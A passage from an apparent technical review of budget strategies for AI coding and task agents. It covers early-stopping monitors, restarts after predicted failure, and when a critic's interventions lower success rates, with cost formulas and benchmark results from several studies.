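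These gains are probably larger than an agent's own estimates would produce. The ranking uses past success rates, which order tasks more reliably than agents' stated estimates do. Training did little to improve how well stated estimates ranked Hathidara's household tasks. The ranking also uses each task's average cost, known in advance, while taking turns does not. And it does well by putting off hard tasks, so it is of little use to someone who needs every task finished.

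### Stopping a run early

Stopping a run saves its remaining tokens but loses any success it would have reached. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took a policy that already chose its tasks well and added a monitor that could stop runs after five turns. On 250 new tasks, the policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average with the monitor than without it, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. A policy that only stopped runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that only chose tasks.

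In simulations with monitors of known quality, stopping runs began to help only when the within-task AUROC at turn five reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC is probably higher for small budgets because a good policy uses them on easy tasks, where few runs fail.

Other studies report savings from early stopping. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a formula for when it pays:

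new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − k)

Stopping lowers the cost per success only if g > m + k, where g is the share of execution cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original execution cost, and k is the share of successes lost.

The table applies this formula to the token savings of two other systems, leaving out their monitoring overhead. They are the probe cascade of Ruan and colleagues and FailFast, from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), both set to keep 95% of successes.

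| Study | Agents and tasks | Earliest stop | Successes lost | Change in cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, crafting and shopping | Round 1 | About 5% | −9% to −42% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, SWE-bench Verified | After 20 steps | 4% to 5% | −11% to −16% |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Step 5 | 0% to 28% | +0.2% to −31% |

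Ruan and colleagues use a probe at each of the first six rounds and stop the run if the probe's failure score is too high. A successful run must pass all six probes, and each one may stop some successful runs that the others would pass. Two probes that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore search for the combination of thresholds that saves the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of successful runs (the recall). This method saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens at a recall target of 90%, and up to 45.0% at 95%.

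These savings rely on a safety margin of two percentage points, which kept recall close to the target on average but not above it in every test. A formal guarantee requires testing the finished cascade on new runs. If it stops none of n successful runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n). Guaranteeing 97.4% recall therefore takes at least 114 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% takes at least 299. The guarantee applies only to tasks like those in the test.

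FailFast uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and it never stops a run in the first 20 steps. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across the four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4%, while a rule that only counted steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

StopLoss shows that a threshold can transfer poorly to new tasks. Liang and colleagues set the threshold to lose at most 5% of successes. It lost 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successes on SWE-bench Verified, but about 40 of 144 on SWE-bench Pro. The cost per success on SWE-bench Pro still fell by 24%, but anyone who needed those 40 or so tasks done would have to pay to run them again.

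A good monitor can also cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified. Acting on its judgments saved 16% of the execution cost, but monitoring added 45%, so the cost per success rose by 35%.

### Why the results differ

The reported savings and the failed replays are compatible, partly because they use different baselines. The savings for the three systems in the table are measured against running every task to the end, so a monitor can save tokens simply by recognising tasks that the agent can't do. But the policy in the replays already avoided most of those tasks. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, point out that a monitor that detects only task difficulty is a delayed filter. Rejecting the same tasks before the run would save the early tokens too.

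The studies also differ in their tasks, the strength of their agents and the timing of the decision. Ruan and colleagues tested small models on episodes of at most 10 or 20 rounds, so a few rounds can reveal a lot. FailFast monitored stronger agents on longer coding tasks, but it waited 20 steps before deciding. The monitor in the replays had to decide after five turns of a coding run. As described earlier, signs of failure tend to be clearer later in a run and in weaker agents. But none of the savings figures shows how much of the saving comes from recognising bad runs and how much from recognising hard tasks.

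### Starting again

Stopping can also free up tokens for another attempt at the same task. This raises the chance of success only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one.

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed 147,002 coding runs by open models to test whether restarting runs with low predicted success works better than letting them continue. In the main test, each task had a cap of 75,000 tokens, and a run could be stopped at 20,000, which left 55,000 for a new attempt. With Qwen3.5-122B in the SWE-agent harness, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the half with the lowest predicted success solved 20.7% and used an average of 69,900. Across 224 combinations of agent, budget and restart rule, continuing was better in 216 and tied in seven.

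In this setting, the scores were no better than chance at predicting which runs of the same task would succeed. Restarting the runs with low scores still solved 2.0 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number at random. Most of that gain (1.7 points) came from restarting more often on hard tasks, where a restart was less likely to discard a run that would have succeeded.

Restarts work better when the new attempt can use the old one's work. RestartSmart, the second half of Wang and colleagues' system, gives the new attempt the old code edits as an optional patch but none of the old conversation. With a looser threshold that allowed false alarms on 25% of successful runs, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% and increased token use by 43.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms raised the success rate only to 66.8% and increased token use by 18.2%.

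### When interrupting an agent does harm

A monitor can also intervene without ending the run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% with the least harmful version of this intervention. On GAIA, it fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. Two other models lost much less, but neither improved on these benchmarks.

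The critic may be less accurate than its AUROC suggests, because its test data came from only 21 tasks and mixed steps from different tasks. But even a perfect critic, interrupting only the runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the harm with a simple equation. If f is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

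change in success rate = f · r − (1 − f) · d

Intervention helps only if the failure rate f is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of successful runs it ruins. For an agent that fails 30% of the time, r must be more than 2.3 times d. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so the equation predicted a gain. In the full test, warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

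Most of the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Stronger agents may also have less to gain from advice. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 give feedback during the run, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot before allowing a monitor to intervene. If intervention ruins successful runs at a higher rate than it rescues failing ones, they suggest letting the agent finish several runs and choosing the best. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised the success rate by 7 to 11 points, but this approach requires a second full run and a judge that can tell which run is better.
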